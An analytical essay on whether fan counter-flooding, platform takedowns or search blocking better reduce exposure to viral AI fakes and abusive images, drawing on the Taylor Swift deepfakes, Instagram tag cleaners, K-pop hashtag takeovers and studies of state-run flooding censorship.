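# Flooding, Takedown and Search Suppression as Responses to Viral Synthetic Media

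## Three ways to respond to a viral fake

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that people make or alter with AI. They include deepfakes, which show real people doing or saying things they never did or said. Some synthetic media cause harm as they spread. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual imagery of a real person created or shared without that person's consent, whether it came from a camera or an AI model. A fabricated news picture can lead people to act on an event that never happened.

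Anyone who wants fewer people to see a viral fake has roughly three options. Counter-flooding means posting large amounts of other material under the same name, tag or search term to make the harmful posts harder to find. Takedown means that the service hosting a post, file, account or site removes it. Search suppression makes material harder to find while leaving it online, for instance by blocking a query or ranking some results lower. In the last week of January 2024, Taylor Swift's fans and the social media platform X (formerly Twitter) between them tried all three on one set of sexual AI fakes of the singer.

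### The Swift images, January 2024

Press reports allow a fairly close reconstruction.

- By 6 January at least one of the images was online, according to Ben Decker, founder of the threat-intelligence firm Memetica, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches* (2024).
- On Wednesday 24 January the images went viral on X, a day or so after they had appeared in a group on a messaging app. One post stayed up for about 17 hours and collected more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts before X suspended the account behind it. The count is The Verge's, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*.
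- On Thursday 25 January the fans' response was under way. They filled X with ordinary pictures of Swift under the tag #ProtectTaylorSwift and reported the offending accounts in bulk. Late that day or early on Friday (accounts differ) X announced that its teams were "actively removing all identified images".
- On Friday 26 January the White House called the images alarming. Some had by then reached Facebook, according to CBS News' *Taylor Swift deepfakes spread online, sparking outrage*.
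- On Saturday 27 January anyone who typed Swift's name into X's search box got an error message, according to NBC New York's *Taylor Swift’s name not searchable on X*. The block had gaps, and X described it as temporary.
- On Monday 29 January, in the evening, X lifted the block. Earlier that day viral posts had claimed that X was hiding Swift's support for Joe Biden, a rumour that Snopes looked into and found false.
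- On Tuesday 30 January a search for the name worked normally again, though at least one related phrase apparently stayed blocked, according to The Fitzhugh's *X restores Taylor Swift searches after deepfake explicit images triggered temporary block* (2024).

Reported view counts vary. *X lifts ban on Taylor Swift searches*, a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, cites the New York Times for a count of 47 million views of one image. That is close to The Verge's number, so both probably describe the same post. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reports 27 million views in 19 hours. The smaller count over a longer time suggests a different post, but nobody outside X can check.

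People quickly drew conclusions about what had worked. Some fans told NBC that mass reporting had brought the images down. In a Washington Post story that the Press Herald carried, Rosie Nguyen, an influencer and start-up founder, credited Swift's fans for the account suspensions. According to Snopes, the images kept spreading despite X's removals, so X resorted to the search block.

None of this can be tested, because X released no data on how many people saw the images each hour or how they came across them. On the Thursday, fans were posting and reporting, X was deleting, other users were uploading new copies, and discussion of the original post was leading people to look for it. If views fell on Friday, any of these could be the reason, and so could loss of interest. Separating these causes would require X's logs and a comparable set of images that nobody had flooded or removed.

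The search block cannot have prevented any of the most-viewed post's 45 million views, because the post was gone by Thursday and the block began on Saturday. The block may have kept people from seeing some of the copies. It also interfered with the flooding, because a person who searched for Swift's name on Sunday saw an error message instead of the fans' concert pictures.

Swift's case is also a poor guide to what happens to other people. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2024) noted in a letter that fake pornographic images of a 17-year-old actress were still on X more than a month after she reported them. Caryn Marjorie, a social media influencer, told the journalist Brian Contreras that an account posting deepfakes of her stayed online despite her repeated reports. Being unknown makes removal even harder. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes an example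 in *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*. In September 2025 a user of Instagram, which Meta owns, posted a sexualised video, reportedly AI-generated, that impersonated a private woman. Meta left it up after two users reported it, and later explained that it had no sign the woman was real because she had not complained herself. The Board ordered the video's removal. Private individuals are a large share of the targets, accounting for 22.7 percent in the sample of sexualised images made by X's chatbot Grok that Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected in February and March 2026 for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. The law has changed since Swift's case, at least in the United States, where the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove NCII on request.

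### Exposure and the routes to it

All three responses aim to reduce exposure, which can be measured in two ways. Impressions are the number of times content appears in front of someone, and reach is the number of different people who see it. A million impressions could mean that a million people each saw it once, or that ten thousand people each saw it a hundred times.

The public number on an X post is a count of impressions. X's *About view counts* explains that a view counts wherever a logged-in user sees the post, whether in the home feed, in search or on a profile, and that the same person can count more than once. So "45 million views" means at most 45 million people. X's then chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, told the US Senate that the platform had about 245 million users on an average day in 2023 (*Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino*, 2024). If every view had come from a different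 person, the post would have reached the equivalent of 18 percent of that daily audience. The real share was lower, by an unknown amount. The count also leaves out copies that other accounts posted and any spread on other platforms.

Counting posts is an even worse substitute. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), deepfakes made up 9.2 percent of the posts collected from right-leaning users and 3.9 percent of those from left-leaning users, but within every political group they typically drew fewer views than other posts. The share of posts alone would therefore overstate how much of what people viewed was fake. Totals also don't show who the viewers were, and for someone in a faked sexual image, fifty views by classmates may well be worse than fifty thousand by strangers.

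How people reach the content also matters. A feed shows users posts they did not ask for, which a ranking system picks based on whom they follow and what is getting attention. A hashtag page gathers every post with a given label, so anyone can add to the page by using the label. Search responds to a query, so the user has to be looking for something, but a person looking for tour dates types the same name as a person looking for the fakes.

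These routes reinforce one another. During the Swift episode, a search for "Taylor Swift AI" brought up the images, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*. In some regions, X also listed that phrase as a trending topic, showing it to people who had not searched for it. One fan told the Washington Post that the fakes had "consumed" her feed, where a search block would not have stopped them.

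### What each response acts on

Counter-flooding leaves the harmful posts up but makes them a smaller share of what a tag or query returns. Much of its appeal to fans is that it needs no permission from the platform, but it works only if the platform's ranking shows the new posts in the same place as the old ones. It differs from counter-speech, which is a reply or correction meant to change what a poster or onlooker thinks or does, because a photograph of Swift on stage only takes up space in the results.

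Takedown reduces the supply of a fake. Once the host removes a post, it disappears from the feed, the tag page and search results, and links to it stop working. No other response covers all these routes at once. But removal applies only to a particular post or file, and other people may hold copies or make new versions. New versions have become easier to make. According to Fontana and colleagues, a person once had to find a tool, supply a picture, generate the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else. With Grok on X, generating and publishing the image are a single step.

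Search suppression makes a fake harder to find. X's block on searches for Swift's name is the bluntest form. A service can also rank certain results lower or de-index a page, which means dropping it from a search engine's results while the page stays up. Decker saw X's block as a stopgap for a company that could not be sure it had found every copy. That seems right, because a platform can block a query without knowing where any of the images are.

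Suppose 10,000 people search for a singer's name in an hour and each looks at twenty results, five of them abusive. That makes 50,000 harmful impressions. If fans post enough to bring the abusive results down to one in twenty, harmful impressions fall to 10,000. If the platform removes all five posts, they fall to zero until someone uploads a copy. If the platform blocks the query, they also fall to zero, but the fifteen harmless results disappear too. Of the three responses, only takedown also removes the five posts from people's feeds.

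### Abuse and disinformation

So far "harmful" has covered both abusive images and disinformation. An abusive image harms the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake, while disinformation does its harm when somebody believes it or at least cannot rule it out.

The Swift images are the example of abuse, and a picture of a railway bridge is the example of disinformation. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in northwest England. It caused no reported damage, but a photograph that seemed to show a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half for safety inspections, and 32 services ran late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The rail minister, Hendy (2025),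 said in *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, that Network Rail had handled the picture like any other unconfirmed report.

The number of people who saw the picture hardly mattered in Lancaster, because only one organisation had to take it seriously for trains to be disrupted. Once inspectors knew that the bridge was sound, the picture could not stop any more trains, even if it stayed online for years. A prominent label reading "AI-generated, bridge intact" would have achieved most of what deletion would.

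The same kind of label does very little when the fake is sexual. The Oversight Board reached this conclusion in July 2024, when it ruled on two AI-made nude images, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one. The Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* attributes the harm to people sharing and viewing the images, and not solely to confusion about whether they are authentic. The Board called removal the only effective protection. Its reasoning is hard to fault, although it is a judgment about the nature of the harm and not a measurement of what removal achieves.

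Responses that suit abusive images can also be a poor fit for false news. Deleting a false news picture protects people who have not yet seen it but leaves everyone else believing it, unless someone also tells them the truth. Search suppression can get in the way of correction. If a platform had blocked searches for the Lancaster bridge that night, it would have hidden the fake along with any post explaining that the bridge was standing. Flooding search results with accurate reports about a bridge both dilutes the fake and corrects it, whereas flooding them with concert photographs only dilutes the abusive images, and each view of one still does its full harm.

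Officials and platforms have often treated deception and non-consensual sexual imagery as one problem. In her remarks on the Swift images, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, urged platforms to stop "misinformation and non-consensual intimate imagery", according to Fortune's *White House deplores alarming sexually explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift* (2024). X had a separate rule for each. Its rule on synthetic media, quoted in The Independent's *‘Disgusting’ explicit Taylor Swift AI images circulated on X/Twitter despite platform rules* (2024), covered media that "may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm". Under that wording, a sexual fake captioned as fake might be allowed to stay. When X announced the removals, it cited its ban on non-consensual nudity, which does not require proof that a viewer was fooled.

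Some fakes both deceive viewers and distress people who know they are fake. In April 2018, a deepfake pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub spread widely amid a campaign of abuse against her. Debunking it might have helped with viewers who thought it was real. Ayyub knew from the start that it was fake, but seeing it still made her seriously ill, according to Ms. Magazine's *If It Can Happen to Taylor Swift*.

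## How flooding makes a post harder to find

When someone opens a tag or searches for a name, their chance of seeing a harmful post depends on how many harmful and harmless posts there are, how many they look at, and how the platform orders them. Flooding changes only the number of harmless posts.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Call the number of harmful posts under a term h and the number of other posts c. If the platform shows them in random order, any given result is harmful with probability

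p = h / (h + c)

and harmless with probability 1 − p. Someone who looks at k results sees only harmless posts with probability (1 − p)^k, and so meets at least one harmful post with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

(This treats every result as a fresh draw, which is close enough when the list is much longer than anyone will read.)

Suppose there are 500 abusive posts under a singer's name and a searcher looks at 20 results. If fans have put up 10,000 other posts, 20 for every abusive one, the searcher still has a 62 percent chance of seeing at least one abusive post. At 100,000 fan posts, the chance drops to just under 10 percent. Fans would need almost a million posts to get it down to 1 percent.

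When fans have posted 100,000 concert photos and there are 500 abusive posts, harmless posts outnumber abusive ones 200 to 1. Fans must then post another 200 photos to offset each new abusive copy. Deleting 250 of the abusive posts helps searchers as much as posting another 100,000 photos, because either one doubles the ratio.

Many platforms, though, rank posts instead of ordering them at random, and a post that gets a lot of attention tends to rank high. Suppose each abusive post is 20 times as likely to fill a given slot as a harmless one. Then p = 20h / (20h + c), and the chance at 100,000 posts goes back up to 85 percent.

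| Other posts | Weight of each abusive post | Share of results that are abusive | Chance of seeing at least one in 20 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.8% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.5% | just under 10% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 9.1% | 85% |
| 2,000,000 | 20 | 0.5% | just under 10% |

The weight of 20 is invented, and real weights can be far lower. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* reports that deepfakes made up 6.45 percent of the X posts collected from left-leaning users but drew only 0.5 percent of all views on X, so the average deepfake there probably had a weight below one. Posts like that are easy to dilute, but few people would have seen them anyway. Fans most want to bury posts that have already gone viral, and those have the highest weights.

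### Where flooding works

Flooding by fans works best on lists that show the newest posts first, because popularity doesn't affect the order. Examples include hashtag pages sorted by time and pages that collect the photos in which a person is tagged. An abusive post drops out of the top 20 in about 12 seconds if new posts arrive at 100 a minute, but stays there for 20 minutes if they arrive at one a minute. The current pace matters more than the total, so fans have to keep posting for as long as somebody keeps uploading abusive posts.

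A ranked feed is much harder to flood, because ten thousand concert photos that nobody interacts with may hardly appear in it. Fans can even make harmful posts more visible by replying to them. In October 2025, claims spread that Swift's new album and merchandise contained Nazi symbolism. GUDEA, a start-up that tracks such campaigns, examined more than 24,000 posts from 18,000 accounts on 14 platforms. Rolling Stone India's *Taylor Swift’s Last Album Sparked Bizarre Accusations of Nazism* reported GUDEA's findings that 3.77 percent of the accounts drove 28 percent of the conversation, and that people who challenged the claims made them more visible in ranked feeds. GUDEA did not run an experiment, so it can't say how much of the extra visibility came from the rebuttals, but the mechanism is plausible. If angry replies raise the weight of each abusive post in the example from 20 to 40, the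 chance of seeing one rises from 85 to 97 percent. Fans who want to bury a post are better off posting separately than quoting it or replying to it.

Flooding does not stop people from reaching a post through direct links or private groups. A person who receives a link in a message goes straight to the post, however many other posts there are under the same name.

### Bianca Devins's tagged photos

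In the early hours of 14 July 2019, a man killed 17-year-old Bianca Devins in Utica, New York, and posted photographs of her body online. Refinery29 (2019) reported that they circulated on Instagram for hours before the company removed them. The photographs were real, but like the Swift images, they did harm because people saw them. Devins's stepmother wrote the next day that they haunted her whenever she closed her eyes, according to Good Morning America.

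Other users then began tagging Devins's account in copies of the photographs. On Instagram, a tagged photo appears on a page of the tagged person's profile. Block Party's *Hidden risks* (2023), a guide to Instagram's tag settings, warns that this happens instantly unless the person has changed those settings, which Devins could no longer do.

About a dozen people, mainly girls and young women, set up accounts to bury the photographs. They called themselves tag cleaners, and several spoke to The Verge for *Instagram ‘tag cleaners’ are fighting against digital vandalism* (2019). One teenager, Taylor, had spent more than a dozen hours uploading over 900 pictures of pink grids, flowers and clouds, each tagged with Devins's account. Others posted cartoon characters or rainbows. Most of the tag cleaners had never met Devins, and many hadn't heard of her before her death.

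The volunteers also reported the photographs, and they had good reasons to do both. Valerie, who was 15, pointed out that people can save and share a picture before a report takes effect. Another tag cleaner said that people whose accounts were shut down opened new ones. Some posts were cruel memes that didn't show the body or break Instagram's rules, so reporting them achieved nothing and flooding was the only tool the volunteers had.

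Conditions were close to ideal for flooding. The abuse was concentrated on one page, probably few people were posting it, and Valerie's description of pushing images "to the bottom" suggests that the newest photos appeared first. The Verge described the result as a wall of beautiful images. But Instagram was deleting photographs at the same time, usually within minutes when the reporter flagged them, and by the time the article came out it appeared to have removed all the tagged photos of Devins's death. The flowers surely spared some people from seeing those photos, but it's impossible to say how many because nobody counted the visitors who saw them before or after the flowers went up.

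### K-pop fans and #WhiteLivesMatter

Korean pop fans were experienced at flooding long before 2020. When a search for a singer's name brought up hostile posts or a scandal, they would "clear the searches" by posting the name alongside positive phrases. One 16-year-old in London told Paper she helped do this about twice a week.

In June 2020, as protests over a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd spread across the United States, white supremacists promoted a day of action on social media under the tag #WhiteLivesMatter. On 3 June, K-pop fans filled the tag with memes and "fancams", which are clips of a favourite performer on stage. They also made much of #MAGA and #BlueLivesMatter useless for the day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *K-pop fans flood social media to support Black Lives Matter* (2020). Mic's *K-pop stans are drowning out white supremacist hashtags online*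 described Instagram's #BlueLivesMatter page as overwhelmingly decoys, with only an occasional post supporting the police.

The fans had an easier job than the tag cleaners. Supporters use a tag like #WhiteLivesMatter as a meeting place, and most will probably give up on it if nine posts in ten are clips of boy bands. The same ratio would do very little for somebody pictured in an abusive image. If one result in ten is abusive, a person who looks at 20 results has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one abusive post.

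The evidence for the takeover is what journalists saw on the day. An earlier case suggests how much of a tag opponents can occupy. *Divergent discourse between protests and counter-protests* (Gallagher, Reagan and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 860,000 tweets and found that a significant portion of the use of #AllLivesMatter came from Black Lives Matter supporters who had hijacked it. Many of them argued directly against the slogan, so they were engaging in counter-speech as well as dilution. The study covers what people posted, so it doesn't show what people saw when they opened the tag.

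### Did Swift's fans drown out the images?

Newell and Riedl (2025) interviewed Swift's fans in depth about the events of January 2024. They describe how fans reported the images to get them taken down, and flooded X and the relevant hashtags to make the images harder to find. The tag cleaners had also combined these two tactics. The interviews also covered whether the platform or its users should be responsible for dealing with such images, and Newell and Riedl conclude that fans who act together can have a real influence on how a platform is run. Interviews can help explain why people posted, but they can't establish how many other people saw fewer images as a result.

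Some fans organised to report posts. Matilda, a 21-year-old in London, joined an 80-person group chat called "taydefenders", whose members shared posts that broke X's rules with one another and reported them. X took down some of the most-shared posts she reported but told her that others broke no rule. She called reporting "hit and miss" in a Washington Post story that the Press Herald carried. These mixed results gave fans a reason to flood X as well as report posts.

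Within days, New America's *Utilizing the Online Crowd* (2024) made the boldest claim for flooding, that the #ProtectTaylorSwift posts "essentially drowned the images out". Popular Science gave nearly the opposite account, in which large numbers of fakes kept appearing for days and slowed only after X blocked searches for Swift's name. Neither article gives figures to support its account, and the timing doesn't prove that the block caused the slowdown.

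There is some reason to doubt that flooding makes a post much harder to find. A harmless post dilutes only the results for terms it contains, so a concert photo tagged #ProtectTaylorSwift does nothing to the results for "Taylor Swift AI" unless it includes that phrase too. Germain's *Outraged fans fight back against Taylor Swift AI porn images* reported that some fans posted thousands of banal images using phrases such as "Taylor Swift AI", but thousands may not be enough. If there were 5,000 such posts and 500 abusive ones, a person looking at 20 randomly ordered results would have an 85 percent chance of seeing at least one abusive post. With only 50 abusive posts, the chance would be 18 percent. Nobody has published the real numbers, and ranking would probably raise both chances.

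Germain also noted that some of the fakes were still on X during the campaign, and the Australian broadcaster SBS reported that several remained visible. These reports don't refute the claim that fans drowned out the images, since flooding leaves posts online. But people also saw the fakes in their home feeds, and ordinary pictures under a hashtag don't push a viral post out of a feed. The fans may well have made the fakes harder to find in some searches for some hours, but there is no good reason to think they drowned out the images in general.

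Fans' reporting may have mattered more than their flooding. They mass-reported one account with over 480,000 followers, and X banned it. X might have banned the account anyway, but the ban stopped it from posting to those followers, which flooding could not have done.

Nobody seems to have tested this claim, although it would have been easy to save the first 20 results for each phrase every ten minutes, from several accounts, and count the fakes. Fans' impressions are a poor substitute, partly because some platforms hide reported material only from the person who reported it. A fan who reported an image could therefore stop seeing it while everyone else still saw it. The Applied Social Media Lab (2026), a Harvard group, criticises this practice in a white paper on intimate-image abuse.

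### What flooding costs

Taylor's 900 photos in a dozen hours work out at about 75 an hour. At that pace, the 100,000 posts in the example would take one person more than 1,300 hours, or 33 working weeks. She was reusing the same few pictures, so there wasn't much room to go faster by hand. (AI agents could post far faster, with consequences of their own.)

Volunteers also have to look at the material they are trying to hide. The tag cleaners kept refreshing Devins's page to see what was new, and several told The Verge that they were exhausted. Naomi, one of them, called the work draining and warned others not to go into it blindly. If part of the harm of a sexual image comes from people viewing it, as the Oversight Board has said, then every volunteer who looks at one to check whether the flood is working adds slightly to that harm.

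People who post in bulk can also lose their accounts. After K-pop fans took over the tag #ImpeachBidenNow in January 2021, several people believed that Twitter had suspended them for taking part (The Star, 2021). Twitter wouldn't discuss the case but pointed to rules that seemed to permit such takeovers. Two days later, The Star's *Did K-Pop fans hijacking the ‘#ImpeachBidenNow’ hashtag violate Twitter’s rules?* (2021) suggested that the fans might have broken the rules without knowing it.

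Flooding also risks advertising the tag. Platforms list terms that many people are suddenly using, and a post meant to bury something counts as a use. Viswanath observed in *K-Pop Stans Took Over #WhiteLivesMatter On Twitter* that #WhiteLivesMatter was trending on 3 June 2020 partly because of the K-pop fans themselves. "Taylor Swift AI" was already trending when Swift's fans began posting under it, and their posts can only have helped keep it there.

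The effect of flooding on total exposure depends on how many more people search. In the example, going from 10,000 to 100,000 harmless posts cut each searcher's chance of seeing an abusive post from 62 percent to just under 10. If the trend multiplies the number of searchers by more than about six and a half, the attempt to hide abusive posts will expose more people to them than before the flood grew.

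A flood also buries posts that people need. On 2 June 2020, the day before the #WhiteLivesMatter takeover, many people posted black squares under #BlackLivesMatter, intending only to show support. According to MTV's *K-pop Fans Are Flooding Racist Twitter Feeds With Fancams And Fan Art*, the squares swamped the practical information activists had been sharing under the tag. A victim has the same trouble when she wants to document abuse for the police or report every copy. With 100,000 harmless posts in the way, she would have to go through about 200 posts to find each abusive one. If the fake is a news picture, a flood of unrelated photos hides the corrections along with the fake.

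Flooding hides true information just as well as false information. K-pop fans have used it to clear search results of real scandals as well as smears, and governments have flooded social media for their own purposes.

Unlike pink clouds, some posts can also cause harm. *This is a deepfake!* (Li and Pang, 2025) describes a 2023 scandal over a clip that seemed to show a Thai actress kissing a man. Some fans insisted that the clip was a deepfake, and one swapped the face of the actress's manager into it to show how easy deepfakes are to make. The parody amused other fans and cast doubt on the original. Three days after the clip appeared, the actress apologised and said somebody had filmed her without her consent. People hostile to the actress later used the parody to attack her and mock her manager.

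### Victims with no following

Not many people can call on this kind of help. *Multilingualism, Transnationality, and K-pop in the Online #StopAsianHate Movement* (2025), a study of a campaign against anti-Asian racism, found that K-pop fans made up at least 27 percent of the users in its English-language data. They averaged 2.9 tweets each, compared with 2.5 for users as a whole. But about 95 percent of their tweets were retweets, which spread existing posts and add little new material to a hashtag. Few other groups could supply that many willing people at short notice, and K-pop fans choose their own causes. The Intercept (2020) wrote that fan activism "won't easily be harnessed to anyone’s agenda".

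Fans have helped other stars in similar ways. In November 2025, a user turned a photo that the Nigerian singer Ayra Starr had posted into a fake nude. The account behind the image soon disappeared, probably because fans had reported it, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Fans Defend Ayra Starr After AI Nude Edit Goes Viral*. New America was enthusiastic about Swift's fans but accepted that not every victim can expect this kind of action.

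At Taylor's pace, a thousand fans could put up 100,000 posts in an hour and twenty minutes. To match that, a woman and two friends would each have to work full time for eleven weeks.

A victim may also have nothing to flood. 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* reports that in the first week of January 2026, strangers began messaging Kylie Brewer about a page somebody had set up in her name on a subscription site. A friend also told her that a picture of her, possibly made with AI, was going around. Posting thousands of harmless pictures under her name would not have affected the subscription page. GZERO Media raised the case of a teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake of her. If they share it in a group chat, there is no tag or search page to fill.

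## What government flooding shows about drowning out posts

Hardly anyone has measured how flooding by volunteers affects the number of people who see the targeted post. The best evidence on flooding comes from campaigns by governments and their supporters, because researchers could study them through leaked emails, platform logs and archived tweets.

In *Censored* (2018), a book about the Chinese internet, the political scientist Margaret Roberts divides censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment, which works only if people know the rules, so it draws attention to what the government wants to hide. In China it falls mainly on journalists, activists and entertainers. Friction makes information slower or more expensive to reach. Flooding surrounds it with irrelevant posts that are easier to find. In an interview with Farrell, *China is weaponizing online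 distraction*, Roberts classes deleting posts and rearranging search results as friction, so takedown and search suppression would both count as friction. She argues that friction and flooding work because internet users are mostly impatient, and small differences in effort can greatly change what they read.

Flooding appeals to censors because it doesn't draw attention to what they want to hide. It can also help in a crisis, when people want news badly enough to put up with obstacles to finding it. Chinese officials mostly post about other subjects, but volunteers who post under the tag they are trying to bury can draw attention to it by making it trend.

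### China's paid posters

Many people have long suspected the Chinese government of hiring people to pose as ordinary citizens online, nicknamed the "50-cent party" after the rumoured fee per post. Journalists and most academics assumed that these people argued with the government's critics. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) was the first large-scale check of these beliefs.

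In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit, which gave researchers 43,757 posts of known origin. More than 200 government agencies, including the tax and sports bureaus, had written over 99 percent of them. The researchers found no evidence that anyone earned 50 cents a post.

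The researchers wanted to study what such accounts posted outside Zhanggong, so they needed to identify the accounts without relying on the content of the posts. In 100 randomly chosen counties, they looked for accounts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, that had ten or fewer followers and had commented on or forwarded the local government's posts. They then messaged a sample of the account holders, complimented their writing and asked whether they had experience of online commenting or "public opinion guidance". Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of known posters from the leak and 19 percent of other Weibo users. Only 6.5 percent replied, but the close match with the known posters is some evidence that the rule worked.

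The posts rarely contained arguments. About 80 percent of the leaked posts and 64 percent of those from the 100 counties were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Only 4 percent of the county posts expressed a position on anything controversial.

The posts also came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. highlighting three popular posts about Xinjiang. By 8 p.m. it was telling the city government about hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". Another 3,500 posts followed a railway explosion in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. The largest burst, of more than 18,000, came around Qingming, a festival honouring the dead that has often been an occasion for protest. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to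 distract people from anything that might bring a crowd onto the streets. The Shanshan emails fit that well, but the festival burst is weaker evidence because a propaganda office would probably post about martyrs then anyway.

The study's best-known number, 448 million posts a year, is a rough extrapolation. The archive held 30,215 posts from one year. The researchers had found 1,031 likely accounts in Zhanggong, but only 202 appeared in the leak, so they multiplied by about five to get 154,216 posts, or 0.53 per internet user. They then scaled up to the province, and from there to China's 618 million internet users. They used about 20 million internet users for the province in the first step but 14.68 million in the second, which raised the rate to 0.73. If Zhanggong is typical, its own rate would give about 328 million posts for the whole country, which is still an enormous operation.

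More than half of the posts, though, went on government websites. The other 212 million were mixed in with about 80 billion posts on commercial platforms, or roughly one in 380. (The published ratio, one in 178, seems to use all 448 million.) That is too few to hide other posts by volume, so any hiding must have happened during the bursts.

King and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how distracting the posts were. The government's persistence does not prove that the posts worked either, because officials will keep writing them if they get credit for doing so, whether or not anyone reads them.

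### Changing the subject in Venezuela

From 12 February to 8 May 2014, protesters who wanted to force out President Nicolás Maduro blockaded parts of Caracas. For *Elites Tweet to Get Feet Off the Streets* (2018), Munger, Bonneau and colleagues collected more than 100,000 tweets that 121 members of Venezuela's National Assembly sent before, during and just after the blockades.

They wanted to know how widely each side's tweets ranged. A topic model, which is a program that groups words that tend to occur together, estimated the share p_i of each side's tweets that went to each topic i on a given day. From those shares they calculated the Shannon entropy,

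H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

A higher H means a more scattered message. H is 0 if every tweet is on the same topic and 2 if four topics get equal shares.

When the protests began, government politicians' messages became more scattered and the opposition's became more focused. Government politicians also used more long hashtags that were messages in themselves, including a call to disconnect from the protest camps. The difference in focus was short-lived, since the government side began narrowing its message again in mid-March, and the researchers could not fully reproduce it with another topic model.

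Government politicians competed for attention by bringing up other subjects, while posting fewer tweets than the opposition (43,093 against 62,423). Munger and colleagues did not measure whether changing the subject drew attention away from the protests.

### Spam under protest hashtags

Spam aimed directly at a protest hashtag is closer to what fans do. In *Five Incidents, One Theme*, Verkamp and Gupta examined five cases from 2011 and 2012, two involving China and one each involving Russia, Mexico and Syria. The spam differed too much from case to case for them to generalise about it, but in every case the spammers had registered their accounts in blocks with automatically generated usernames.

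Thomas, Grier and Paxson, in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, studied an attack in Russia using unusually good data, including Twitter's login records and search results. After the disputed parliamentary election of December 2011, people used hashtags such as #триумфальная, named after the Moscow square where protesters gathered. On 5 and 6 December, 25,860 fake accounts sent 440,793 tweets under 20 such hashtags, mixing gibberish with political jeers. The researchers could not identify the attackers, who had probably bought the accounts from a dealer with nearly a million of them. Ferran (2011), in *How to Stop a Twitter Revolution*, imagined a young Muscovite searching for the protest and finding hundreds of unrelated or pro-government messages.

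At its peak, the attack produced 1,846 tweets a minute, about six times the average rate of the real users in the study. If real users were tweeting at their average rate then, they would have written about three of the newest 20 tweets. Someone could learn from three tweets that there is a protest, but perhaps not where the police are.

Thomas and colleagues also measured what searches returned, so their study comes closer to showing what readers saw than the work on China and Venezuela does. Twitter offered a list of the newest tweets and a default list ranked by relevance, which favoured popular tweets and accounts close to the searcher's own interests and contacts. The ranked searches returned 53 percent fewer bot tweets than the newest-first searches. This is good evidence that ranking can weaken a flood, but it doesn't show how many people missed the protest news, because some may have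 scrolled past the spam and others may have given up.

### Chinese city names, November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people. Many blamed China's strict COVID-19 rules for hampering the victims' escape, and protests broke out in several cities. People who searched Twitter for the Chinese names of those cities found mostly escort advertisements and other adult content. Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, put the share of spam at more than 95 percent, according to Computing's *Twitter flooded with Chinese spam, obscuring protest news*. He wrote that it initially looked like "an intentional attack", according to Semafor's *Twitter's Chinese sex bots may just be sex bots*. NPR (2022) later counted over 3,500 spam accounts, with a peak on 28 November, but reported that researchers warned against blaming the Chinese government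 on that evidence.

In the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, Stamos's colleague David Thiel argued that much of the surge was an illusion. Platforms often take several days to remove spam, and they remove it in batches. A search of past tweets therefore returns most of yesterday's spam and much less of last week's, making it look as if spam has just increased. Thiel checked this by repeating a search for 39 city names.

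| Date of search | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | 21–29 November | Peaks on 27 and 28 November |
| 30 November | 15–30 November | Plenty of spam before the fire, and a much smaller peak on 28 November |
| 4 December | 29 November–4 December | Far more tweets than at the November peaks, although the protests had largely ended |
| 8 December | 23–28 November | The original peak of about 70,000 tweets on 28 November cut almost in half |

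A rise on 27 November remained, but it came largely from real tweets. Thiel also reasoned that a government trying to bury the protests would have targeted protest hashtags, not city names. The spam also persisted, and DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community on X* (2024) reported more than a thousand accounts posting it in mid-May 2024, eighteen months after the fire.

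Somebody may still have added to the spam on purpose, but there is no good evidence of it. The motive made no difference to people looking for news, and Thiel agreed that the spam had drowned out real posts about the protests. The spam also appeared in Twitter's "Top" results, so ranking protected users less than the Russian case might suggest.

To tell a deliberate flood from ordinary spam, researchers need a record of normal activity before the event, saved as the posts appeared. They need the same kind of record to evaluate volunteer flooding. A researcher who first searched for the Swift fakes a week later would have missed every copy X had already deleted, and might have credited the fans for their absence.

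### What carries over to volunteers

Volunteers can match the output of a local propaganda office, at least for an evening. Five people working at the pace of Taylor, the tag cleaner who posted about 75 pictures an hour, would have made more than 900 posts in the two and a half hours after Zhanggong's email about Xinjiang. But volunteer groups lack the office's ability to call on the same staff repeatedly.

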